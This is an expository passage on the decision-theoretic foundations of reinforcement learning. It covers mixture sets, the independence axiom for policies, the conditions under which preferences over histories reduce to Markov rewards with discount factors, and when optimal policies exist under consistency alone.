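Steps 2 to 4 of the proof don't depend on what a lottery is made of. They only mix things and use a few rules about mixing. In 1953 Israel Herstein and John Milnor turned these rules into a definition. A *mixture set* is any collection of objects with an operation $x\lambda y$, read as "$x$ with weight $\lambda$ and $y$ with weight $1-\lambda$", that satisfies three rules:

- $x1y = x$
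- $x\lambda y = y(1-\lambda)x$
- $(x\lambda y)\mu y = x(\lambda\mu)y$

The third rule means that adding more $y$ to a mixture of $x$ and $y$ gives the same result as mixing $x$ and $y$ once in the right proportions. On any mixture set, preferences that satisfy the four axioms have a utility function $u$ with $u(x\lambda y) = \lambda u(x) + (1-\lambda)u(y)$.

The three rules also allow mixtures that don't resemble averages. Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, gives an example with three objects, in which any proper mixture of $x$ and $y$ is $y$, any proper mixture of $y$ and $z$ is $z$, and any proper mixture of $z$ and $x$ is $x$. A utility that respects mixtures must be constant on this set, because $u(y) = \lambda u(x) + (1-\lambda)u(y)$ forces $u(x) = u(y)$, and likewise for $z$. Mongin proves that a mixture set is equivalent to a *convex* set, where mixtures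 are ordinary weighted averages, exactly when it satisfies two more conditions. Mixing two different objects with the same third object must leave them different, and the order of mixing three objects must not matter.

Mongin also notes that the theorem needs less than the usual assumption that people reduce a lottery over lotteries to its overall odds. Suppose a lottery gives $1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise a second lottery, which gives $1 with probability 1/3 and $2 with probability 2/3. The three rules reduce this to an even chance of $1 or $2. But they don't reduce compound lotteries with three different prizes, so two such lotteries can have the same overall odds and still count as different objects. Mongin doubts that this extra generality is worth much and recommends starting from the stronger conditions or directly from a convex set.

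For policies, the generality carries a warning. Per-step mixing also satisfies all three rules, since it averages lists of action probabilities. The theorem therefore applies to it too, but with drastic results. In the L/R environment, a utility that respects per-step mixtures must have the form

$$c + w_0\,\pi(L) + w_1\,\pi(L \mid L) + w_2\,\pi(L \mid R),$$

where the three probabilities are those of L at the start, after L and after R. Two policies that always start with L produce the same histories whatever they would do after R. If they are to tie, $w_2$ must be 0, and by the same reasoning so must $w_1$. Only the first action can then matter. Draw-once mixing has no such consequence, so the choice of mixing operation does much of the work in an independence axiom for policies.

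### Ranking only the lotteries that policies can produce

So far the axioms have covered every lottery over histories. We can also restrict them to the lotteries that policies produce in one known environment. Suppose there are finitely many observations and actions, the interaction ends after a fixed number of steps, and the agent remembers everything.

The set of reachable lotteries is then convex, because Kuhn's policy reproduces any draw-once mixture. It also has finitely many corners. An agent following a stochastic policy could make all its random choices in advance, by drawing one action for every history it might face. The resulting list is a deterministic policy. The agent uses each entry at most once, so drawing a list and following it gives every history the same probability as the original policy. Every stochastic policy is therefore equivalent to a draw-once mixture of deterministic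 policies, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies. This makes the set a *polytope*, the general term for shapes such as polygons and pyramids.

For the L/R environment, the polytope contains all lotteries over the four histories, so it is a tetrahedron with corners LL, LR, RL and RR. A different environment shows the agent a fair coin toss and then lets it choose L or R once, so its histories are HL, HR, TL and TR. Every policy gives HL and HR a combined probability of 1/2, so the reachable lotteries form a square inside the tetrahedron of all lotteries over these histories, with the four deterministic policies at the square's corners.

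Since mixtures of reachable lotteries are reachable, we can require the four axioms to hold for these lotteries alone. The theorem for mixture sets then gives a utility that respects mixtures. As Mongin notes, such a function on a convex set is a linear function plus a constant, which means we can write it as $\sum_h D(h)\,u(h)$ for some number $u(h)$ on each history. Axioms about policies alone therefore already yield a utility over complete histories. (Splitting that utility into a reward for each step takes a further axiom.)

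However, this utility is no longer unique. In the coin environment, add 1 to the utility of each heads history and subtract 1 from each tails history:

| History | Original utility | Changed utility |
|---|---|---|
| HL | 1 | 2 |
| HR | 0 | 1 |
| TL | 0 | −1 |
| TR | 1 | 0 |

No policy can affect the coin, so every policy gains 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails, and its expected utility stays the same. But HL and TR tie under the original utility, and HL is better by 2 under the changed one, so the change is more than a rescaling. We could even add one constant to the heads histories and an unrelated one to the tails histories, which would shift every policy's expected utility by the same amount. Comparisons between policies determine only the utility differences that a policy can control. For example, indifference between "always L" and "always R" means that HL exceeds HR by as much as TR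 exceeds TL.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives a close parallel for decisions such as whether to treat a patient with a new drug. It lets utility depend on what would have happened under every available option. A person's ranking of treatment policies for one fixed population determines their utility only up to a scale and an arbitrary term for whatever the decision can't affect, such as the patient's characteristics. If we don't know the person's beliefs either, different combinations of beliefs and utilities can also produce the same ranking. In the coin environment, someone who thinks heads has probability 1/2 and assigns a difference of 1 to the choice after each side will rank policies exactly like someone who thinks heads has probability 3/4 and assigns a difference of 2/3 after heads and 2 after tails.

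### Which lotteries should the axioms cover?

Bowling and colleagues want to state a goal before specifying the environment, so they apply the axioms to all lotteries, reachable or not. In the coin example, suppose someone moves the agent to a new environment where it can decide how the coin lands. It has no reason to favour heads under the original utility, but under the changed utility it would give up as much as 2 units of utility to secure heads. All its rankings in the first environment fit both utilities, so we can't infer from them which behaviour the designer wanted. The designer could settle this by comparing HL for certain with TR for certain, though no policy in the first environment produces either lottery.

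Koch and colleagues choose a wide domain for the same reason. They ask the decision-maker to compare a policy in one population with a different policy in another, as an official might when the budget covers only one of two cities. They include policies that depend on facts nobody could observe when deciding, such as how a patient would respond to each treatment. Rankings of all these combinations determine a utility that is unique apart from its scale and an added constant.

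Completeness is much more demanding when the domain includes all lotteries over histories. The designer then needs an opinion about a world in which a fair coin always lands heads, and no choice in the actual environment could show whether that opinion is right. A wide domain also requires one utility function for all environments. For example, a guest might take an apple from a full bowl but leave the last one. The guest's preferences may satisfy the axioms for each bowl separately, but the guest prefers taking an apple to taking nothing when the bowl is full and has the opposite preference when one apple is left. A single utility function can represent both preferences only if the history records how many apples were in the bowl.

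The polytope argument narrows the dispute, at least for agents with full memory and a fixed number of steps. If an agent's preferences over reachable lotteries satisfy the axioms, they can be extended to all lotteries by choosing one of the utility functions that fit them. Preferences over reachable lotteries are therefore enough to rank policies in a known environment. Using the same goal in another environment requires comparisons that the first environment may not provide.

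### Orderings that no utility can express

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy orderings each can express. One way is to assign a number to every trajectory and rank policies by its expected value. They show that in an environment with finitely many possible trajectories, any ordering that can't be expressed this way must violate independence or continuity. It can't violate completeness or transitivity, because they count only complete and transitive orderings as objectives.

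The result depends on three conditions. First, the number of possible trajectories is finite. This is restrictive because trajectories never end in this setting, so an agent that can choose freely between two actions at every step has infinitely many possible trajectories. Second, policies are ranked only by the trajectory lotteries they produce. Third, the axioms apply to every lottery over the possible trajectories, including those that no policy can produce.

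This last condition matters because Subramani and colleagues consider only policies that depend on the current state, and the lotteries these policies produce need not form a convex set. For example, the forgetful L/R agent can follow "always L" or "always R" but not their draw-once mixture. The violation may then appear only when we extend the ordering to lotteries that no permitted policy can produce. If the agent has full memory and the interaction has a fixed length, the polytope argument makes the third condition unnecessary, and the violation must occur among reachable lotteries.

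Two of their examples carry over to the L/R environment. In the first, the goal is to produce a particular trajectory with at least some threshold probability, and exceeding the threshold adds no benefit. Suppose the trajectory is LL and the threshold is 1/2. LL for certain and ½LL + ½RR both meet the goal, so they tie. If each is mixed half and half with RR, the probability of LL falls to 1/2 for the first, which still meets the goal, and to 1/4 for the second, which doesn't. The first mixture is therefore strictly preferred to the second, which violates independence.

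The second is a *lexicographic* ordering, which considers one objective first and uses another only to break ties. Suppose the lottery with the higher probability of starting with L is always preferred, and ties are broken by the probability that the second action is L. Mixing two lotteries with a common third shrinks the differences between them in both probabilities by the same factor, so independence holds. Continuity fails because LL is better than LR and LR is better than RR, but no mixture of LL and RR is exactly as good as LR. Any chance of RR makes the mixture worse than LR, and without RR the mixture is just LL, which is better than LR.

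No real-valued function can represent this ordering. The policies that share a given probability of starting with L would need their own interval of values, and no two of these intervals could overlap. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more probabilities between 0 and 1 than fractions.

Subramani and colleagues conclude that if preferences over trajectory lotteries ought to satisfy independence and continuity, there may be little to gain from a more expressive way of stating objectives. Someone who finds a threshold goal sensible can instead take that as a reason to reject independence.

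### Is independence a reasonable demand?

The main argument for independence, as in the earlier example of the fruit and the chocolate, is that the outcomes in a lottery exclude one another. Bread and butter are better together because people eat them together, but a coin that gives bread on heads and butter on tails never gives both. The method for measuring strength of preference relies on this too, since the step from B to A has to be worth the same whatever happens on tails. (A separate argument concerns agents that change their plans once part of the uncertainty is resolved.)

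The parts of a physical mixture are present together, so they can interact. Mongin reports that two different gasolines, each with an octane number of 100, can blend into one with an octane number of 105. The objection to independence is that the parts of a lottery can sometimes complement each other too.

Bowling and colleagues use the L/R environment to argue that goals with a constraint on an average can violate independence. In a simple version, each L produces one unit of output, each R saves one unit of energy, and the goal is to maximise expected output while saving at least one unit of energy on average. RL ranks above LL, because RL produces 1 unit and saves 1, while LL produces 2 but saves nothing and so fails the requirement. Now mix each of them half and half with RR, which produces nothing and saves 2. Both mixtures meet the requirement, but the one with LL produces 1 unit on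 average and the one with RL only 1/2. The ranking reverses because RR saves enough energy for the mixture with LL to meet the requirement.

How convincing this is depends on where the average occurs. If a thousand robots share a power supply and each tosses its own coin, about half play RR, and the energy they save is available to the others. But then the outcome that matters is what the whole fleet does, and preferences over lotteries over fleet outcomes can satisfy independence. If a single robot acts once, it plays either LL or RR, so the average never occurs and energy saved in one case is not available in the other. A defender of independence will say that the constraint is misconceived here. A critic can answer that some requirements are about probabilities. For example, a regulator may cap the chance of an accident, and a designer who has to comply cares about that chance as well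 as about what happens.

People may also care about what would have happened otherwise. In an example from Koch and colleagues, a judge can release people who are awaiting trial or impose cash bail. Five in six would avoid rearrest if released, and six in seven would with bail. If the two outcomes are statistically independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 1/7 of people (about 14%) and causes one for 5/42 (about 12%). A judge who gives a rearrest avoided by release twice the weight of one avoided by bail will choose release, since 12% is more than half of 14%. This judge is maximising an ordinary expected utility and satisfies all four axioms, provided each outcome includes what would have happened under the other decision. The choice looks like a mistake if all that matters is how many people avoid rearrest.

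Gelman and Mikhaeil objected that, in Russian roulette, the same numbers lead to the absurd conclusion that a one-in-six chance of death is better than a one-in-seven chance. Koch and colleagues reply that a utility can suit one decision but not another.

Adding detail to the outcomes protects independence, but the axiom then rules out fewer choices. Two mixtures have a common part only if that part is the same in every respect that the outcomes record. Koch and colleagues show this for the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that violates independence if outcomes are sums of money. When each outcome also records which option the person took, the parts that seemed common no longer match, and the violation disappears. If each outcome recorded the entire lottery it came from, no two lotteries that anyone could face would have a common part, and independence would not constrain real choices.

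Independence therefore constrains preferences only if something limits what counts as part of an outcome. Bowling and colleagues limit it to a history of observations and actions. The observations may be the designer's, which can include more than the agent's. A designer who cares about the energy use of a whole fleet can then include it in the history, but only if the designer can observe it.

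## When can the preferences be written as a reward for each step?

The four axioms assign a utility to each complete history, but a reinforcement learning agent usually receives a reward at every step. We can always convert the utilities into rewards for each step. Let $h$ be the history so far and $t$ the next *transition*, meaning one observation and the action that follows it. If we set the reward for $t$ to the change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, the rewards along any history add up to its utility.

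However, this reward depends on everything in $h$. For the person who wants the two actions in the L/R environment to match, a second action of L earns 1 if the first was L and 0 if it was R. A *Markov* reward depends only on the current transition, and the four axioms don't guarantee that one exists. Bowling and colleagues identify the additional axiom needed to guarantee it.

### An axiom about delay

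Write $t \cdot A$ for the lottery that puts the transition $t$ in front of every history in $A$. The lotteries here are over finite histories of any length, including the empty history $\varepsilon$. *Temporal γ-indifference* requires each transition to have a discount factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$p\,(t \cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t \cdot B) + (1-p)\,A, \qquad \text{where } p = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}.$$

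When $\gamma(t) = 1$, a fair coin chooses between two histories, and one of them has to be delayed by $t$. The axiom requires you to be indifferent to which one is delayed, even if you like one far more than the other. When $\gamma(t)$ is below 1, a delay makes what follows matter less, and the delayed history gets a larger share of the mixture to compensate.

This uses the earlier method of measuring strength of preference by mixtures. By the classical utility theorem, the two sides have equal expected utility. Multiplying both by $1 + \gamma(t)$ and rearranging gives

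$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

For example, let $\gamma(t) = 1/2$, $u(A) = 10$ and $u(B) = 4$. Putting $t$ in front has to shrink the gap of 6 to a gap of 3, so if $t \cdot B$ is worth 5, $t \cdot A$ must be worth 8. The mixture weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the two sides are indeed equal:

$$\tfrac23 \times 8 + \tfrac13 \times 4 = \tfrac{20}{3} = \tfrac23 \times 5 + \tfrac13 \times 10.$$

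Had the gap stayed at 6, $t \cdot A$ would be worth 11 and the left side 26/3, so the indifference would fail.

To get a reward, choose the utility scale so that $u(\varepsilon) = 0$, let $B$ be the empty history, and let $r(t)$ be the utility of $t$ on its own. For any history $h$, the equation becomes

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

In the example, $r(t) = 8 - \tfrac12 \times 10 = 3$. Applying the formula repeatedly turns the utility of a whole history into a discounted sum of rewards. Conversely, if utility has this form, then $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)u(A)$ equals $r(t)$ for every $A$, and the axiom follows. The five axioms together are therefore necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward with discount factors between 0 and 1. The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor.

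The discount factor is part of the preferences here, and the engineer isn't free to set it for convenience. A constant value below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and a value of 1 throughout gives total or average reward. If $\gamma(t) = 0$, nothing after $t$ matters, as at the end of an episode. Bowling and colleagues also describe an algorithm that recovers rewards and discount factors from comparisons, using the utility of each transition taken once and taken twice in a row. If L is worth 1 and LL is worth 1.9, for instance, $\gamma(L)$ must be 0.9. (If a transition is worth 0 on its own, repeating it reveals nothing about its discount factor, and we need a different continuation.)

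### Memorylessness and additivity

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already proposed two other axioms for the same purpose. *Memorylessness* says that a shared past never affects a comparison between futures:

$$A \succeq B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad t \cdot A \succeq t \cdot B.$$

The trajectories all come from one environment, so $A$ and $B$ have to start in the state where $t$ ends. Memorylessness resembles independence, except that it lets us ignore what has already happened rather than what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

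The proof is short. For a fixed $t$, both $u(A)$ and $u(t \cdot A)$ respect mixtures, and by memorylessness they rank lotteries identically. Utilities are unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, so

$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(A) \quad\text{with } m(t) > 0.$$

Each transition thus has a reward and a multiplier on everything that comes later. The multiplier can be greater than 1, but it is always positive, so it can't change which continuation is best. If every policy has a well-defined value, some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

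These preferences can still differ greatly from a sum of rewards. Suppose choosing L first in the L/R environment earns 1 but multiplies the value of what follows by 0.1, while choosing R first earns nothing and leaves what follows unchanged. At the second decision, L is worth 10 and R is worth 8. L is better than R at each decision taken separately, but LL is worth only $1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2$, while RR is worth 8.

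*Additivity* excludes such cases. It says that if two lotteries each contain a part that begins with the same trajectory, with the same probability, we can replace that trajectory in both without changing the ranking. For any trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ that end in the same state,

$$p(\tau_1 \cdot A) + (1-p)C \succeq p(\tau_1 \cdot B) + (1-p)D$$

holds exactly when it holds with $\tau_2$ in place of $\tau_1$. The remainders $C$ and $D$ may differ, which makes this stronger than memorylessness. With different remainders, we can measure how strongly someone prefers $A$ to $B$ after a given past, so the past may change neither the direction of the preference nor its strength.

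To see why the multiplier must be 1, start from a lottery that gives $h$ or the empty history with equal probability, and compare it with itself. Put $t$ before $h$ on one side and before the empty history on the other. By additivity, the two sides stay equally good:

$$\tfrac12 (t \cdot h) + \tfrac12 \varepsilon \;\sim\; \tfrac12 t + \tfrac12 h.$$

Hence $r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h)$, so $m(t) = 1$ unless every possible continuation is worth 0, in which case the multiplier makes no difference. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh concede that additivity is hard to interpret directly, and suggest checking one of its consequences, that we can optimise the undecided parts of a trajectory separately and ignore the parts already fixed. Additivity still allows ordinary discounting, because if the environment ends with probability $1 - \gamma$ at each step, the expected undiscounted sum equals the discounted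 one.

| Axiom added to the classical four | Utility of $t$ followed by $h$ | Multiplier on the future |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | $r(t) + m(t)u(h)$ | Any positive number |
| Temporal γ-indifference | $r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$ | Between 0 and 1 |
| Additivity | $r(t) + u(h)$ | Always 1 |

Bowling and colleagues prove that additivity corresponds to their own axiom, temporal γ-indifference, with $\gamma(t) = 1$. They also state that memorylessness corresponds to it when $\gamma(t)$ may be any number from 0 upwards, but their proof assumes that $\gamma(t)$ is positive. Zero has to be excluded because $t \cdot A$ and $t \cdot B$ would then tie even when $A$ is strictly better than $B$, which violates memorylessness. Neither temporal γ-indifference nor memorylessness implies the other, because only the first allows a transition to end an episode ($\gamma(t) = 0$) and only the second allows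 one to make the future count for more ($\gamma(t) > 1$).

### A different discount factor for each state and action

Multipliers above 1 appeared earlier in the 2019 paper by Pitis, who ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy instead of histories. He argues that a trajectory is awkward to judge on its own. For example, if an agent risked entering a dangerous region but happened to avoid it, our opinion of the trajectory may depend on what the agent would have done there.

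In place of memorylessness he assumes *dynamic consistency*: the ranking of two plans for what to do after an action is the same just before the action as just after it. The same uniqueness argument then gives

$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}[U(s',\Pi)],$$

where the left side is the utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\Pi$ from the next state $s'$. The discount factor $\Gamma(s,a)$ is positive and can vary with the state and action.

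His "Cliff Example" illustrates why a single discount factor may not be enough. An agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, and it can drop down a level but can't climb. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Heading straight for the low path is worth 80 from the middle path and 70 from the high path. Each of these last two values falls by 10 if the agent first takes one more step along its current path.

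With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for a step along the high path has to be $60 - 0.9 \times 70 = -3$, which makes staying there forever worth −30. For the middle path, the reward is $70 - 0.9 \times 80 = -2$, and staying is worth −20. The correct values are 50 and 0, so the order is wrong too. Pitis shows that no other fixed discount factor below 1 solves the problem. Giving each path its own discount factor does solve it. A reward of 25 with a discount factor of 0.5 on the high path, and a reward of 0 with a discount factor of 0.875 on the middle path, reproduce all the figures.

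The rewards of −3 and −2 still suffice for an agent that behaves optimally, since they give the correct value to heading straight down. In general, for any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, exactly one reward function reproduces the utility of following the optimal policy and of departing from it once. But the fixed discount factor may rank worse policies in the wrong order, which matters if the agent never finds the optimal policy and has to choose among them.

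Whether a discount factor should be allowed to exceed 1 depends on which histories the preferences have to cover. The economists Meyer and Epstein derived similar formulas but capped the discount factor at 1. They assumed that utilities are bounded and that preferences cover every sequence of steps. If a step with a discount factor of 2 could be repeated before some valued history, each repetition would double the value, which would eventually exceed any bound. Pitis replies that the repetition may be impossible, just as no chess player can make the same opening pawn move three times in a row. He requires only that what happens after $n$ steps matters less and less as $n$ grows. A factor of 2 is then acceptable if a factor of 1/4 always follows it.

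### When the best action depends on an earlier one

The "entailment" example from Abel and colleagues is a simple goal that no Markov reward can express. An agent visits two states and has the same two actions in each. The acceptable policies are those that choose different actions in the two states. We can reproduce this in the L/R environment if the state records only whether the agent is making its first or second decision. LR and RL are then acceptable, while LL and RR are not.

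Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards at the two decisions. Then

$$[r_1(L) + \gamma r_2(R)] + [r_1(R) + \gamma r_2(L)] = [r_1(L) + \gamma r_2(L)] + [r_1(R) + \gamma r_2(R)],$$

since both sides contain the same four terms. The left side is the combined return of LR and RL, and the right side that of LL and RR. If LR and RL are both optimal, neither LL nor RR can do better, so to reach the same total both must be optimal too. The choice of $\gamma$ makes no difference.

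Whether such a reward exists can depend on the requirement that all acceptable policies be *equally* good. If LL, LR and RL are acceptable and RR is not, any reward for each step that makes the first three optimal also makes RR optimal. If every acceptable policy only has to beat every unacceptable one, rewarding L more than R is enough. The original example still fails under this weaker requirement, because the two totals would still have to be equal.

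Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed with a Markov reward, and the share that could be expressed fell as the policies within a set became less alike. Random sets of policies probably don't resemble the goals that people choose, so the result is better evidence of the limits of Markov rewards than of how often designers run into them.

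Bowling and colleagues reply that the goal violates temporal γ-indifference. It satisfies the four classical axioms, since we can give LR and RL a utility of 1 and LL and RR a utility of 0. But after a first L the better continuation is R, and after a first R it is L. With discount factors that can't be negative, R on its own would have to be both better and worse than L. (Their explanation mentions only one of the two first actions, but the contradiction needs both.)

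As with the goal of matching actions, recording the first action in the state is enough. Subramani and colleagues prove that a *reward machine*, which tracks relevant past events and selects the reward accordingly, can express such an ordering. They also prove that a Markov reward can't, even with an added term for the policy's action probabilities.

Another option is to use several rewards at once, as in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023). For example, one reward could count Ls and another Rs, and a policy would be acceptable if the expected value of each count was at least one. This classifies the four deterministic policies correctly. However, tossing a coin to choose between LL and RR also gives one L and one R on average, so a mixture of two unacceptable policies would be acceptable. That violates independence, whereas adding the first action to the state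 doesn't.

Any utility becomes Markov if the state contains the whole history, so a sceptic could say that enlarging the state concedes the point. In practice, it matters how much the state has to hold. The L/R example needs only one extra bit. Recording full histories is far less practical, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and an agent would rarely see the same one twice. Penalising the variance of the return can also make the best action depend on past rewards, but such a penalty generally violates independence too.

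### Combining objectives with different discount factors

A goal can require memory even if each of its parts has a perfectly ordinary Markov reward. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals:

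| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. If the agent evaluates its options the same way each day, it will keep postponing work and play forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

The problem comes from temporal γ-indifference. Adding the same day to the start of two plans multiplies the difference in their play value by 0.5 and the difference in their work value by 0.9. The combined value would therefore need a discount factor of 0.9 for two plans that differ only in work value and 0.5 for two that differ only in play value, so no single factor works for that day. Mixing policies in suitable proportions produces such pairs, and the general proof uses the same idea.

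The general theorem assumes that each objective, and the combination, satisfies the classical axioms and dynamic consistency. It also assumes *Pareto indifference*, meaning that if every objective ranks two options as equal, so does the combination. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values, with fixed weights, plus a constant. Pitis proves that if objectives can have different discount factors and each one has some influence, no combined preference that ignores the past satisfies all these conditions.

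He solves this by letting the weights change with the history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the example, the weights start at 1 and, after the first day, become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work on the second day is now worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$, while playing once more is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 2.7 = 2.68$, so the agent keeps to its plan. Tracking the weights adds only one number per objective to the state, much less than storing a full history.

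A designer could avoid the extra memory by imposing one discount factor on both objectives. But the agent would then always play, whatever the shared discount factor, because play earns 0.5 a day and work earns 0.3. The people who hold these objectives may not accept that as a fair combination. Pitis leaves open whether there is an objectively correct discount factor that would justify overriding the ones they hold.

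A drawback of changing weights is that they bind every later day to the first day's priorities. Pitis thinks this is a strong reason not to insist on dynamic consistency over long periods, and proposes gradually forgetting the old weights. He tests this in a version of the example where the agent's taste for play shifts over ten days towards playing only occasionally. If the agent never forgets, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by the first day's standards. If its weights move a tenth of the way towards its current priorities at each step, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. By the first day's standards, that is worth 3.105, about 3% less.

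## How much of the independence axiom does an optimal policy need?

Rewards for each step let an agent find a best policy one decision at a time. If the agent knows how valuable each possible next situation is, it can compare its actions by averaging those values, without comparing whole policies. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that the existence of a best policy doesn't depend on all the axioms behind this arithmetic. If the agent remembers everything and the interaction has a fixed length, a complete and transitive ranking needs only consistency, which is one half of independence, to have an optimal policy. It doesn't need the other half or continuity.

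### The Direct Preference Process

Their framework, the *Direct Preference Process*, has finite sets of observations and actions, a fixed number of steps, an environment, and a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are complete histories. It has no rewards, and the next observation may depend on the entire history. In one of their examples, the agent is a language model, the observations are a user's messages, and the actions are the model's replies. People who train such models often compare outputs instead of scoring them. Earlier results guaranteeing that a best policy exists assumed that a hidden reward produced these comparisons.

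L. G. Mitten looked for similar conditions in 1974, but his framework requires a separate ranking of policies for each state. The Direct Preference Process uses a single ranking of lotteries, which is closer to the feedback people give.

Write $D^\pi(h)$ for the lottery over complete histories that results if the agent has reached the history $h$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from there. A history is *attainable* if some policy reaches it with positive probability. In this notation, the earlier definition of an optimal policy $\pi$ requires

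$$D^{\pi}(h) \succeq D^{\pi'}(h) \quad\text{for every attainable } h \text{ and every policy } \pi'.$$

### Working backward without numbers

By the main theorem, a deterministic optimal policy exists whenever the ranking of lotteries over attainable complete histories is complete, transitive and consistent. Adding a fair coin to the L/R environment helps show how the proof works. The agent plays L or R, sees the coin land heads or tails, and plays L or R again. LHR is the history in which it plays L, sees heads and plays R.

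We start with the second decision. After L and heads, the agent picks whichever of LHL and LHR ranks higher, and it chooses the same way after the other three combinations. Suppose that after a first L it would pick LHL on heads and LTR on tails. Playing L first then leads to the lottery ½LHL + ½LTR. Playing R first also leads to a definite lottery, and the agent picks the better of the two.

This procedure is safe only if the best second decisions, chosen separately, also form the best plan. Consistency guarantees that they do:

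$$\tfrac12 LHR + \tfrac12 LTL \;\preceq\; \tfrac12 LHL + \tfrac12 LTL \;\preceq\; \tfrac12 LHL + \tfrac12 LTR.$$

Each comparison changes one half of the lottery and leaves the other half unchanged. With more than two possible observations, we replace the continuations one at a time and combine the comparisons by transitivity. Colaço Carr and colleagues state this as a lemma: if $A_i \preceq B_i$ for every $i$, then $\sum_i \alpha_i A_i \preceq \sum_i \alpha_i B_i$ for any probabilities $\alpha_i$.

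For the general proof, suppose we have worked backward and already have a policy $\pi$ that is optimal from every history one step longer than $h$. Write $ha$ for $h$ followed by the action $a$, and $hao$ for $ha$ followed by the observation $o$. For any other policy $\pi'$,

$$D^{\pi'}(h) = \sum_a \pi'(a \mid h) \sum_o e(o \mid h,a)\, D^{\pi'}(hao) \;\preceq\; \sum_a \pi'(a \mid h) \sum_o e(o \mid h,a)\, D^{\pi}(hao).$$

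The lemma lets us switch to $\pi$ after the next observation without making anything worse. The right side is a mixture of the lotteries $D^\pi(ha)$, one for each action $a$. There are finitely many actions, so one of these lotteries is at least as good as all the others. By the same lemma, it is also at least as good as their mixture, so $\pi$ should choose the corresponding action at $h$.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the Bellman optimality equation does the same job:

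$$V(h) = \max_a \Big[\, r(h) + \sum_o e(o \mid h,a)\, V(hao) \Big].$$

Here $V(h)$ is the highest expected sum of rewards available from $h$ onward. The equation works because an average never falls when one of the numbers in it rises. Consistency gives lotteries the corresponding property, so the argument doesn't need numerical values. The theorem replaces the equation with the condition $D^\pi(h) \succeq D^\pi(ha)$ for every attainable $h$ before the end and every action $a$. If no change to a single action improves the policy at any point, no larger change does either.

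Even when preferences satisfy all four classical axioms, an optimal policy may not exist if the agent has infinitely many actions or no time limit. Suppose the agent picks a whole number $n$ and gets a utility of $1 - 1/n$. A larger number is always better, so there is no best choice. The same happens with two actions and no time limit if stopping at step $t$ is worth $1 - 1/t$ and never stopping is worth 0. Stopping later is always better than stopping earlier, but never stopping is no better than stopping at the first step, so there is no best plan.

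### Why a consistent agent doesn't gain by randomising

Suppose $B$ is at least as good as $A$, and apply consistency with $B$ itself as the third lottery. Mixing $B$ with $B$ leaves it unchanged, so

$$B = pB + (1-p)B \;\succeq\; pA + (1-p)B.$$

No mixture of $A$ and $B$ is better than $B$. The same argument, with $A$ as the third lottery, shows that no mixture is worse than $A$. In the published version of their paper, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup extend the first result to any finite set of lotteries, so the best lottery in the set is at least as good as every mixture of its members.

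An agent with full memory can reproduce any stochastic policy by randomly drawing a deterministic one at the start. Under consistency, the best deterministic policy is therefore at least as good as every stochastic policy. An agent that strictly prefers a mixture to both of its parts violates consistency as well as full independence, and so does any objective that rewards randomising.

This result requires memory. The absent-minded driver's best plan produces a lottery that isn't a mixture of the lotteries his deterministic policies produce, so the corollary doesn't apply to him.

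### A ranking with no optimal policy

Completeness and transitivity aren't enough by themselves. Colaço Carr and colleagues show this with an example, restated here for the L/R environment with a coin. A lottery's score is the expected number of Ls if every history in it begins with R and heads, and *minus* the expected number of Ls otherwise. Every lottery has a score, so ranking lotteries by score is complete and transitive.

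| Policy | Score from the start | Score after R and heads |
|---|---|---|
| Always play R | 0 | 0 |
| Play R first, then L only after heads | −1/2 | 1 |

At the start, no policy can guarantee heads, so every L counts against the agent and the best policy is never to play L. Once the agent has played R and seen heads, playing L as its second action scores 1 and playing R scores 0, so a policy must play L to be best from this point. But it must play R here to be best from the start. No policy can do both, so none is optimal.

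The ranking violates consistency. RHL is strictly better than RHR, but mixing each half and half with RTR gives scores of −1/2 and 0, which reverses the order. So playing L after R and heads is good if heads was certain but bad if tails was possible.

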